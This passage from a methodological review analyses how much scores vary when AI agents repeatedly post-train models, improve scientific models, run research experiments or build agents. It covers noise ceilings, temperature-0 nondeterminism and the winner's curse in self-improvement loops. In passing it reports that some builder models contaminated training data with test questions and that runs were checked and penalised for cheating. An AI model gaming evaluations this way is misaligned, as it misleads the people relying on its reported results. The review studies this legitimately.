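With invented SDs of 3 points for the builds and 2 for the training, one training per recipe gives a total SD of 3.6, and averaging three trainings gives 3.2. More retraining can't bring the SD below 3, because it doesn't reduce the variation from the builder's choices. An experimenter who retrains a single recipe with many seeds measures only $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ and learns nothing about what the builder would do on a second attempt. Fixing the seed makes one script repeatable, but it doesn't remove chance differences between two different scripts, since changing the model or the batch size also changes how the script uses the random numbers.

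*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve a base model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. The training procedure is largely fixed. In each of five rounds, the agent selects data from a public repository, chooses a few settings and an earlier version of the model to start from, then sees scores on practice tests. The final scores come from test questions that the agent never sees. With the base model Qwen3-4B, most standard deviations over three seeds are between one and three points. The largest is 6.9 points, for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on programming.

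It is unclear whether these seeds repeat only the training or the whole run. Wang and colleagues call them "training seeds" and count nine independent curation runs, exactly one for each combination of three agents and three base models, which suggests that they repeated only the training. Yet they also write that they repeated every Claude Code and Codex configuration, following the practice of PostTrainBench, where the whole build starts afresh. And they compare the datasets chosen by pairs of runs with the same agent and base model, which requires at least some complete repeats. The small SDs are evidence that the agents work consistently only if the seeds cover whole runs. In that case the consistency is striking, because two runs of the same agent had on average only 24% of their combined datasets in common.

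Under either reading, several of the reported effects are no larger than the noise. Codex left the programming score 1.2 points below the untouched base model, with a standard error of about 4, so it may have raised the score, lowered it or had no effect. The 6.9-point programming gain with Claude Code and Opus 5 is about six standard errors, so it is much less likely to be noise. Wang and colleagues also ran one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, once in each of three harnesses and found average gains of 4.3, 2.6 and 0.2 points. If the SDs from the other agents apply here and the five subjects vary independently, two single runs would typically differ by one or two points by chance. That could explain the gap between the first two harnesses, but probably not the gap between the first and the third.

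In one run, a data choice had a much larger effect. Claude Code was training the base model Olmo-3-7B under a limit on the total length of the training data. In the first round, it preferred short mathematical solutions because more of them fit. The model learned to answer briefly, and its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. The agent saw this, started again from the base model with long worked solutions, and exceeded the original score in the second round. If the run had stopped after one round, it would have ended with that loss. Agents can recover from a bad choice when they get feedback and can return to an undamaged version of the model.

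### Gains that recur, and one that did not

The clearest evidence of which results repeat comes from scientific tasks. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AGENT4SCI, a collection of 20 published benchmarks from fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy. For each benchmark, they first reproduced the best published model. An agent then has twelve hours and eight H200 processors to improve that model without access to the test data. A second agent scores the result, and a third checks the records for cheating. The third agent found no cheating in the main runs, so penalties for cheating can't have inflated the spread of results here as they probably did in post-training.

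The main results come from one run per agent and benchmark. For six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 three more times. The figures are percentage improvements over the reproduced model, and the last column gives the improvement when the same agent could only tune existing settings:

| Benchmark | Task | Four runs | Mean | SD | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifying changing objects in the sky | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
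| DART-Eval | Predicting chromatin activity from DNA | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD | Cleaning up signals in a dark-matter search | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| CheMixHub | Predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench | Mapping terrain and finding cones on Mars | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 | 45.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta | Computing flows in a power grid | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 | 47.9 | 19.6 | 4.6 |

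On the first five benchmarks, the runs give nearly the same results. Large gains can be as repeatable as small ones. Most of the 46% gain on Mars-Bench comes from replacing the published model's main component with a stronger one, which Opus 4.6 did in every run. Routine tuning alone recovers less than a tenth of that gain, so it doesn't explain why the runs agree.

Two of the four PFDelta runs produced large gains, and the other two improved the model by about 30%. A model for this task predicts the voltages and flows in a power grid and is scored on how badly its predictions violate the balance of power at each point. The original training procedure mostly rewards agreement with known solutions. In the run from the main results, Opus 4.6 added a squared version of the balance error to the training objective, along with some smaller changes. Zhong and colleagues say that the large gains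 depend on finding a reformulation of this kind, which the agent did only in the two better runs. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference, because each PFDelta score is already an average over three seeds.

Zhong and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, gains from engineering are stable across runs while gains from insight vary. This is plausible, since a model has seen standard techniques many times and will produce them again. But the evidence on insight comes from a single benchmark. The "insight" label is also debatable, because their list of familiar engineering tricks includes adding a term to a training objective. The success rate is very uncertain too, since with two successes in four attempts the usual 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%.

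The choice of run on one benchmark, PFDelta, can change which model comes first overall. Opus 4.6 has the highest average improvement over the 20 benchmarks, at 10.4%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.6%. If the main table had used the PFDelta run at 29.4% instead of the one at 64.4%, Opus would have averaged 8.7%, below Sonnet. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues decline to treat the averages as a ranking.

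Single runs on many benchmarks can still answer some questions. Zhong and colleagues tested extra instructions that push the agent toward bolder ideas, better use of its processors and hourly self-checks. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. If the instructions made no difference, 18 or more benchmarks would improve in only about one in 5,000 experiments. For Codex with GPT-5.4, the average also nearly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.1%, but only 12 of the 20 benchmarks improved, and 12 or more would improve by chance about a quarter of the time. These calculations test only whether the instructions help more often than not on these 20 benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmarks.

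### When the product is a finding

An answer to a research question can be simply wrong, and partial credit is harder to come by. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, gave agents questions from 30 published papers about the behaviour of language models and withheld the papers' methods and conclusions. For example, does a model's accuracy depend on where in a long text the relevant passage stands? The agent has to design the experiment, run it and state what it found. Another model then splits this conclusion into separate claims and compares them with those of the original paper. If $P$ is the share of the agent's claims that match and $R$ the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered, the score is

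$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

on a scale from 0 to 100. Each agent attempted each task three times.

On a task about whether models can tell that they are being tested, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 66.7 with an SD of 47.1. The only three scores that fit these figures are 100, 100 and 0, which are as far apart as three scores with that average can be. (This SD divides by the number of runs; the formula given earlier would give 57.7.) Two runs recovered the published finding completely, and the third recovered none of it.

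The overall result for the same agent is 46.7 with an SD of 23.4, but Wang and colleagues appear to combine differences between tasks with differences between runs in that SD. Their ratio of SD to mean for each task is a better measure of variation between runs. Its median is 0.37 for Claude Code and more than 0.6 for the two versions of the OpenHands agent. For the weaker models, the SD equals or exceeds the mean on up to a third of the tasks. With three runs, that can happen only if the best run earns nearly four-fifths of all the points. The experiments date mainly from August 2025, so the averages are weak evidence about current agents. Some of the spread may also come from the judging model, and scores can easily jump between 0 and 100 when a finding consists of only one or two claims.

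Most errors arose when agents planned the experiment or drew conclusions from it, and fewer when they wrote or ran the code. Poor planning doesn't always cause variance, because agents that never find a suitable design fail every time. For example, one task was to test whether a language model predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. The original researchers removed every indication of race from the patient notes and then put back a single label, so that the notes differed only in that label. The agents inserted labels into notes that still contained other clues to race, and Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero in all three attempts. Results vary most on tasks where agents sometimes find a suitable design.

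### Where the spread is small

Several of these studies used Opus 4.6, so their results can be compared with the model held constant. When it had ten hours to post-train a small language model for HumanEval, its scores had an SD of about 10 points. When it had twelve hours to improve published scientific models, the SD was at most 1.5% of the baseline on five of six benchmarks. Converting these percentages to points widens the gap, since 1.5% of the baseline on Mars-Bench is only about a quarter of a point. The model's general reliability can't explain a difference this large.

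One likely reason is that builders in AGENT4SCI, like those in the flight-delay study, have a working solution to fall back on. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the agent can't change most of the training procedure, so it can't easily break it. A builder in PostTrainBench has to build everything from scratch, starting with a model that scores close to zero, and on BFCL the result tends to be either very good or no better than before. But a working start doesn't guarantee consistent results. PFDelta also provides one, as does the *AgentSWE* task in which GPT-5.6 Sol extended a tutoring agent, where scores ranged from 33 to 90. In both cases, some runs found a large improvement and others missed it.

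Results also depend on how failed runs are counted. In AGENT4SCI, Zhong and colleagues repeated the entire run whenever an agent produced no usable model. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 32 runs to produce results for 20 benchmarks, so 12 of its runs, or 38%, failed. On TIDMAD, where it has the best result of all four agents, it succeeded only on the fifth attempt. The Meta-Agent Challenge would have scored such failures at or near zero. Gemini's results in AGENT4SCI cover only its successful runs, so they don't reflect the risk that a user who runs it once will get no usable model.

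Small spreads with Opus 4.6 may not carry over to its successors either. Lim and colleagues chose it after preliminary runs in which Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either varied widely or contaminated the training data with test questions, though they give no figures for this. Claude Code also ran on Opus 5 in ParetoRSI-Gym, and most of its SDs there were below three points. If those seeds do repeat whole runs, a tightly controlled task can keep results within a narrow range even with a more erratic builder.

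## Scoring the same finished system again: measurement noise against real differences

When two runs of one builder get different scores, one system may be better, or the two may be equally good and one scored lower by chance in the final test. Repeating the test averages out the chance differences, but it doesn't stop the builder from sometimes producing a poor system.

### The parts of a score

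Suppose experimenters run a builder several times and score each artifact $m$ times. A standard statistical model treats each score as a sum:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+b_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score of the artifact from run $i$ in its $j$-th scoring. An artifact's true quality is the average score it would reach over endless scorings. The builder's mean, $\mu$, is the average true quality of all the artifacts the builder might deliver. The run's deviation, $b_i$, is the true quality of that run's artifact minus $\mu$. The scoring noise, $e_{ij}$, is the score minus the artifact's true quality. If the artifact is a trained model, random variation in its training is part of $b_i$, because scoring the model again doesn't change it.

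Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the deviations (the between-run variance) and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the noise. If the noise is independent from one scoring to the next, the average score of a run, $\bar y_i$, has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_i)=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}$$

More scorings shrink the noise term towards zero and leave the between-run variance as it was.

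To estimate both parts, experimenters need repeated builds and at least two scorings of each artifact. In an invented example, three artifacts score 62 and 58, 54 and 50, and 40 and 36. Each pair has a variance of 8, which estimates $\sigma_e^2$ and corresponds to a noise SD of 2.8. The three averages are 60, 52 and 38, and their variance is 124. Leftover noise accounts for $8/2=4$ of that, so the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ is 120 and the between-run SD is about 11. With few runs the subtraction can give a negative number, in which case experimenters usually treat the between-run variance as zero.

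If the aim is only to estimate the builder's mean score, scoring a new build helps more than rescoring an old one. With the variances in this example, the average has a standard error of 4.6 for six builds scored once each, compared with 11.0 for one build scored six times. But a new build can take a day of computing, and scoring each build only once doesn't separate the builder's inconsistency from measurement noise.

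### A ceiling on the noise

Lu and colleagues list only one score for each of the 117 builds in the Meta-Agent Challenge, so we can't subtract measurement noise from the differences between builds. However, the size of a test limits how noisy its scores can be.

Suppose the test has $n$ items, each of which the artifact passes or fails, and the same items appear every time. The artifact passes item $i$ with probability $p_i$. A single pass-or-fail outcome has the variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the score (the share of items passed) is

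$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)=\frac{p(1-p)-v}{n}\;\le\;\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the average of the $p_i$ and $v$ is their variance across items. Since $v$ can't be negative, the right-hand side is a ceiling. The noise reaches it only if the artifact has the same chance on every item. Real tests mix easy and hard items, and an item that the artifact always passes or always fails adds no noise at all. An artifact that reliably solves one half of a test and reliably fails the other half would get exactly the same score every time. The ceiling also holds for partial credit, because a number between 0 and 1 with mean $p$ can't have a variance above $p(1-p)$.

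The Terminal-Bench scores are all multiples of 1/89, so that test almost certainly has 89 tasks. For three configurations, the comparison comes out like this:

| Builder and domain | Mean score | Items | Highest possible noise SD | Observed SD of three builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 0.443 | 250 | 0.031 | 0.201 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mathematics | 0.744 | 60 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
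| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminal-Bench | 0.393 | 89 | 0.052 | 0.034 |

On SWE-bench, one of the three agents that Opus 4.6 built repaired 150 of the 250 bugs, and another repaired 54. The observed variance across the three is 41 times the ceiling for measurement noise under independence. If independence holds, noise can account for at most about 2% of the variance, so the agents must differ in quality.

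The mathematics scores are compatible with three equally good agents, but they don't prove that the agents are equal, since the real noise may be well below its ceiling. Three tests of the minimal hand-written agent gave 0.750, 0.750 and 0.700, an SD of 0.029, which is about half the ceiling. But two sets of three scores are a weak basis for comparing SDs. If the builds had no more underlying variance than the repeated tests, a gap between the SDs at least this large, in the same direction, would still occur about 22% of the time. The Terminal-Bench spread for Opus 4.7 is also below the ceiling, and is weak evidence for or against real differences between the agents.

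The same check works for all nine builders in both of these agent domains. With three scores and roughly normal noise, the observed variance is at least $k$ times the true variance with probability $e^{-k}$, or 5% for $k = 3$. On SWE-bench, all the builders except GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 have a variance more than three times the ceiling. On Terminal-Bench, only MiniMax-M2.7 does, with agents that solved nine, three and none of the 89 tasks. The variance for the other eight builders averages 86% of the ceiling. The repeated tests of the hand-made scaffolds were consistent with these results in both domains.

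### When items fail together

The ceiling depends on independence. A crash, an overloaded model service or a missed time limit can wipe out many answers at once. If all items are equally hard and the outcomes of any two items in one scoring have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With 250 items, even a small correlation between items greatly increases the noise. A correlation of 0.16 would raise the standard deviation of the noise for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench from 0.031 to the observed 0.201, and the three agents could then be equally good.

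If an agent normally scores 0.6 but runs so close to the time limit that it loses all its answers in one test out of ten, its noise SD is 0.18. This is plausible for agents that AI builders write, since several in the Meta-Agent Challenge lost all their answers at the time limit. Retesting the science agent by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scored zero would show whether it always fails or failed only that time.

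The repeated tests of hand-made scaffolds are evidence against correlated failures as a general explanation. On SWE-bench, the SDs of Terminus-2 and OpenHands are both within the ceiling, so the test system seems to have been stable, at least on those six occasions. But engineers had used and repaired both scaffolds for a long time, and a program that an AI agent has just finished may be far more fragile.

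### One agent, five very different scores

*AgentSWE* measures scoring noise directly. In ten of its 25 tasks, the builder creates an agent from a written requirement, and in another ten it adds features to an existing product. In the remaining five, it receives a working agent, called the starter, and tries to raise its score on an established benchmark. It has 16 hours and up to five rounds of feedback, and the version with the best development score becomes the artifact.

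The experimenters then scored both the artifact and the untouched starter on the held-out cases. They did this afresh for nearly every builder, so they ended up testing the same five starters again and again, always with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model inside. These are the starters' scores out of 100, in ascending order, with the ceiling worked out from the number of cases:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cases | Starter's scores | SD | Highest possible noise SD |
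|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 100 | 4, 13, 18, 29 | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| τ³ | Handles customer service requests | 40 | 42.5, 42.5, 47.5, 50, 52.5 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| TerminalBench | Works on a command line | 40 | 2.5, 2.5, 10, 25, 35 | 14.5 | 5.6 |
| PinchBench | Does office and research tasks | 40 | 21.3, 27.6, 55.8, 61.0, 67.7 | 20.8 | 7.9 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 25 | 0, 0, 0, 12, 16 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

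Only τ³ stays below its ceiling. The excess on OSWorld comes from a handful of successes and could be chance, but the excess on BrowseComp, TerminalBench and PinchBench is far too large to be chance. Either many cases failed together or something changed between the sessions, such as the load on the model service or the behaviour of the search tools. *AgentSWE* reports the SDs but does not trace their cause.

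Noise on this scale distorts what the builders appear to have achieved. *AgentSWE* measures progress as the percentage of the starter's remaining gap to 100 that the artifact closes:

$$S=100\cdot\frac{J_1-J_0}{100-J_0}$$

where $J_0$ is the starter's score and $J_1$ the artifact's. On BrowseComp, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.6 both delivered agents that scored 35. GPT-5.6 Sol gets an $S$ of 32.3 for this and Qwen3.6 only 8.5, because the same starter had scored 4 in one case and 29 in the other.

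It is hard to decide which figure is fairer. Scoring the starter and the artifact in the same session makes sense because a slow or faulty service then affects both, and the effect partly cancels out. If conditions were poor throughout GPT-5.6 Sol's session, reaching 35 was a real achievement, but if they were poor only while the starter was running, the artifact may be hardly better than the starter.

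A significance test in the paper counts the cases on which the artifact scored higher or lower than the starter. GPT-5.6 Sol's BrowseComp agent scored higher on 32 cases and lower on one, which would be overwhelming evidence of a real difference if the cases were independent. But a search tool that stopped working for half an hour during the starter's test could produce the same pattern, and the test can't rule that out. Alternating between starter and artifact, case by case, would have protected against such an outage.

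Three of the harness comparisons are even more vulnerable to measurement noise because the experimenters measured the starter and the artifact in separate sessions. One of them is GPT-5.6 Sol's best PinchBench result, an $S$ of 33.8 with the Pi harness. The unchanged PinchBench starter scored anywhere from 21 to 68 points, so much of this gain could come from an unusually low measurement of the starter.

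Each score in the paper's repeated builds covers six cases, so the ceiling allows a noise SD of up to 20 points even if the outcomes are independent. At that level, noise alone would produce a spread as large as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's three tutoring agents about 7% of the time, and one as large as that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's three software-repair agents about 10% of the time. These two examples also stand out among 24 combinations of builder and task, so one would expect them to look extreme. Real differences still probably explain most of the spread, since noise reaches its ceiling only if every case swings between no credit and full credit. Scoring the same six artifacts again would have shown how much of the spread was noise, and would have taken far fewer resources than new builds.

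### Sixty thousand attempts at software repair

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the noise of finished agents on a much larger scale. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and tested each combination at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Each of the twelve agents attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each agent stayed the same between repeats, so any variation in its total score is scoring noise.

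The best and the worst of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. A range like this grows with the number of repeats, so the SD is the better measure for comparisons:

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature: mean and SD (%) | Temperature 0: mean and SD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
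| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

For 500 items, the ceiling is 1.7 to 2.2 points at these success rates, and all twelve SDs are below it. So the formula works well when test conditions are steady, which makes the *AgentSWE* starters look even more unusual.

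An SD of 1.5 points is small compared with the differences between builds, but large compared with the improvements developers often report. Two scores of the same agent would typically differ by about 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points, based on one run each, may be just noise.

Their figures also give a second estimate of the noise in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Its SWE-bench test has half as many tasks, so an SD of 1.5 points would rise to about 2.1 points. The median SD of three builds there was 13.6 points. If agents built around Claude Haiku 4.5 are about as noisy as these older open-weight agents, scoring noise makes up only 2 or 3% of the variance in a typical row.

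### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable token, did not make scores more consistent. The SD rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in two. An SD estimated from ten scores has an error of roughly a quarter of its value, so the increases may be chance, but there is no sign of a decrease. Temperature 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

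The variation starts in the arithmetic. Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps four digits might add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds one 0.4 to 1,000 first, it rounds the sum back to 1,000, then does the same with the other 0.4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

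A model computes the score of every possible next token from very long sums of this kind. The graphics processor splits each sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and combines the results. How it splits them can depend on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. Batch size depends on what other requests arrive at that moment, so two identical requests can go through slightly different arithmetic and get slightly different token scores. Bjarnason and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Yuan and colleagues and one by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, that demonstrate such effects from rounding, hardware and batch size at temperature 0.

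This doesn't change most tokens, because the leading candidate is far ahead. But when two candidates have nearly equal scores, a difference in a late decimal place can swap their order.

An agent produces so many tokens that it meets such a near-tie early. Attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. At temperature 0, two attempts by Qwen3-32B with nano-agent typically diverged at the 32nd token, compared with the ninth at its usual temperature. If the risk were the same at every token, the 56 tokens given earlier for DeepSWE-preview would correspond to about a 1.2% chance of diverging at each token, and two attempts would agree for 1,000 tokens only about four times in a million. The real risk surely varies with the text, but a twelve-hour build has no realistic chance of repeating word for word on an ordinary server.

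Tools can also add differences, for example when a command takes longer than usual and reaches its time limit. Results can vary even when researchers run a model on their own machines instead of through a commercial provider. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own machines and used Devstral-2 through its maker's service, and all three varied at temperature 0.

A server that always added its numbers in the same order, whatever else it was processing, would remove the variation due to batching, but would probably be slower. This would help engineers reproduce faults. It would not make a builder more consistent in any useful sense, because a harmless change to the instructions, such as an extra space, could still change how the build goes. The experimenter would repeatedly see one draw from an unchanged distribution.

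### Repeated investigations with an almost noiseless test

In some tasks the final test adds practically no noise, so repeated runs show the variation between runs directly. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests language models on discovering the equations of simulated systems, called "worlds". In one world, the agent can measure two populations of microbes that compete for two hidden food sources. It runs experiments on a limited budget and proposes equations, and the benchmark's software fits the coefficients. Hidden tests check how well the final equations predict conditions the agent never saw, such as much longer time spans. On a deterministic world, the agent succeeds if its error on the hardest group of tests stays below a tenth of the system's variation.

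An investigation, which Ji and colleagues call an episode, corresponds to a run, and the final equations are the artifact. Of the 80 worlds, which come from 20 domains, 64 are deterministic. Testing the same final equations again on those 64 would give the same result, so there is no scoring noise.

Nine models investigated each world once. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other model solved more than 24. Ji and colleagues then had four of the models repeat the work until they had three episodes per world. The two cheapest models did this on all 80 worlds and the two leading ones on one world from each domain:

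| Model | Worlds | Solved in each episode | Never solved | Solved once | Solved twice | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 20 | 11, 13, 13 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 9, 8, 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 18, 18, 16 | 55 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 17, 16, 15 | 58 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The totals barely change between episodes, but the results for individual worlds often do. GPT 6 Astra solved 16 of its 20 worlds at least once but only eight in all three episodes. Across GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a later episode succeeded in 30% of the cases where the first had failed, and failed in 15% of those where the first had succeeded. Gains and losses on different worlds mostly cancel out in the total, much as they did for the combined score in post-training.

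A common summary of such data is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between worlds, with the rest coming from variation between episodes on the same world. The correlation is 0.66 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.45 for GPT 6 Astra. More than half of the variance for GPT 6 Astra is therefore luck in the individual episode. DeepSeek and Gemini are more consistent mainly because they fail most worlds every time, so GPT 6 Astra's lower correlation doesn't make it less reliable in practice. A model that succeeds about half the time has the most room to vary.

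The repeats used new random errors in the measurements, so an agent could also have been lucky or unlucky with its data, but this is probably a minor factor. Ji and colleagues took the data from each of the 490 failed episodes in the main experiment and fitted the true equations to them. The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 55% of cases, and in another 37% they passed when the fit started from the correct coefficients. Only 9% of the failed episodes had data too poor to identify the system. So in most failures the agent had adequate data but proposed the wrong equations. The experimenters' accounts also ran out of credit, and they moved 34 of the 80 repeat episodes of the two leading models to another route for reaching the same model. Differences in how the models were served may therefore have added some variation.

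Ji and colleagues also divided the variance of all 720 outcomes in the main experiment into its sources. For a single model, 41.5% of the variance comes from the difficulty of the domain and 11.2% from the difficulty of the world within its domain. Another 6% comes from models being better in some domains than in others. The remaining 41% is specific to one model on one world, and measuring how much of it is luck requires repeated episodes. The variance across repeated episodes is 63% of this remainder for DeepSeek and Gemini and exceeds it for GPT and Claude. These percentages are rough because the remainder is an average over nine models, while each figure from the repeats covers two.

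Running three episodes on each of 27 worlds costs about as much as running one on each of 80, but it estimates a model's success rate with 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance, because episodes on the same world share its difficulty and repetition can't average that out. For ranking models over many tasks on a fixed budget, adding a new task is therefore usually more useful than repeating an old one. But Ji and colleagues needed the repeats to learn how uncertain GPT 6 Astra's result on a given world is. The Meta-Agent Challenge has only one building task per domain, so it can't average out luck over many tasks.

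## When the search selects lucky candidates

Noise in the development scores helps determine which artifact the builder delivers, while noise in the final test doesn't change the artifact. Two runs could start with the same candidates and still end with very different results because a different candidate got a lucky development score in each.

### Sixty equal candidates

Suppose a builder writes 60 candidate agents, each with a true accuracy of 0.40, and scores each of them once on 30 problems. If every candidate has a 40% chance on every problem, a score has a noise SD of $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/30}$, or about 0.09. The highest of $K$ such scores is expected to be about

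$$p+\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy, $n$ the number of problems and $\kappa_K$ the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 2.32 for sixty. The best candidate should therefore show about 0.61, or 18 correct answers where its ability would predict 12. On new problems it would average 0.40 again.

Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias, or the winner's curse. Each of the 60 scores is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces the bias. The same bias arises when researchers complete several runs and publish the best one. Adding candidates makes it only slightly worse, since $\kappa_K$ is still only 2.51 for 100 candidates. Adding problems reduces it faster. The best of the 60 would score about 0.50 on 120 problems and 0.45 on 480.

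### When one candidate really is better

When all the candidates are equally good, the builder loses nothing by picking the luckiest. Suppose instead that one of the 60 has a true accuracy of 0.50 and the other 59 have 0.40. On 30 problems, the better candidate averages 15 correct answers, while the highest score among the other 59 averages about 18. The better candidate comes first about 13% of the time. If many runs repeated this search with the same 60 candidates, most would deliver an agent at 0.40 and a few would deliver one at 0.50. Selection alone would produce a between-run SD of about 3.4 percentage points. The builder would find the better candidate about 47% of the time with 120 problems and 97% with 480.

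Scoring each candidate four times on the same 30 problems may or may not help as much as using 120 problems. A score depends partly on luck in each attempt and partly on which problems happen to be in the set. With $v$ again standing for the variance of an agent's success rate across problems, $r$ scorings on the same $n$ problems leave a variance of

$$\frac{v}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)-v}{rn}$$

If all problems are equally hard for the agent, $v$ is zero and scoring it four times gives as precise an estimate as scoring it once on 120 problems. Repeated scoring adds no information if the agent always solves the same problems and always fails the rest. Some of the luck in the choice of problems is harmless, though, because an easy set raises every candidate's score without changing their order.

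In a real search, many candidates differ a little. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let $s$ be the SD of true accuracy among the candidates and $e$ the SD of the noise that they don't share. Of the best candidate's apparent lead over the average candidate, the share that is real is

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

With $s=0.05$ and 30 problems, this is 24%. The top score among 60 candidates would be about 0.64, but the candidate that earned it would have a true accuracy of about 0.46. The candidate with the highest true accuracy, about 0.52, would probably be discarded.

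Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite a model's instructions. They picked the rewrite that scored best on a small set of test items, then measured it again on others. With 16 items, the share of the lead that was real ranged from 1% to 51% across nine settings, and the formula predicted these shares fairly well.

### Building on a lucky winner

A builder that improves its work step by step makes this choice many times. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen2.5 models produced four rewrites of an instruction in each of 20 rounds. The program scored them on a fixed set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured true progress on another 600 items that the loop never used.

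After 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the 600 items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Part of the difficulty is that most candidates were worse than the instruction they would replace, so luck accounted for more of the score of those that passed a noisy test. In earlier runs that measured every candidate on held-out items, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were improvements.

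The standard errors in the main experiment also give the spread between runs. On a task of sorting questions into 50 types, the smaller model gained an average of 13.7 points with 16 selection items, and its eight runs had an SD of about 8. With 256 items, the average gain was 24.2 points and the SD was about 2. For a larger model on the same task, the larger set raised the average gain from 14.0 to 20.4 points, but the SD was about 2 with either set. On grade-school mathematics, the larger set brought no clear gain. Each run drew its own selection items, so these SDs include luck in the choice of items as well as in the rewriting.

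A lucky winner also affects later decisions. If the current version scored 10 points above its true level, a new version has to beat that inflated score, so the builder may reject a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They found that later changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 their model predicted for changes tested on fresh items, as expected if new versions had to beat an inflated score. They did not isolate the effect of lock-in, which may also have helped by blocking harmful changes. These loops also had few improvements left to reject, because almost no late rewrite was clearly better than the current instruction.

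This evidence covers only instructions of at most 180 words. A builder that writes whole agents might lose more from accepting a lucky version, since its later ideas build on the accepted code. But it can read its error logs and find good reasons to reject that version, which the fixed rule in this experiment couldn't do.

### Searches for agents that solve competition mathematics

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the same problem in searches for complete agent scaffolds. They compared Meta Agent Search, the 2024 method described earlier, with ShinkaEvolve, a newer system that evolves a population of programs, and with random sampling. In random sampling, a model writes each scaffold from the same prompt without seeing earlier attempts, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one.

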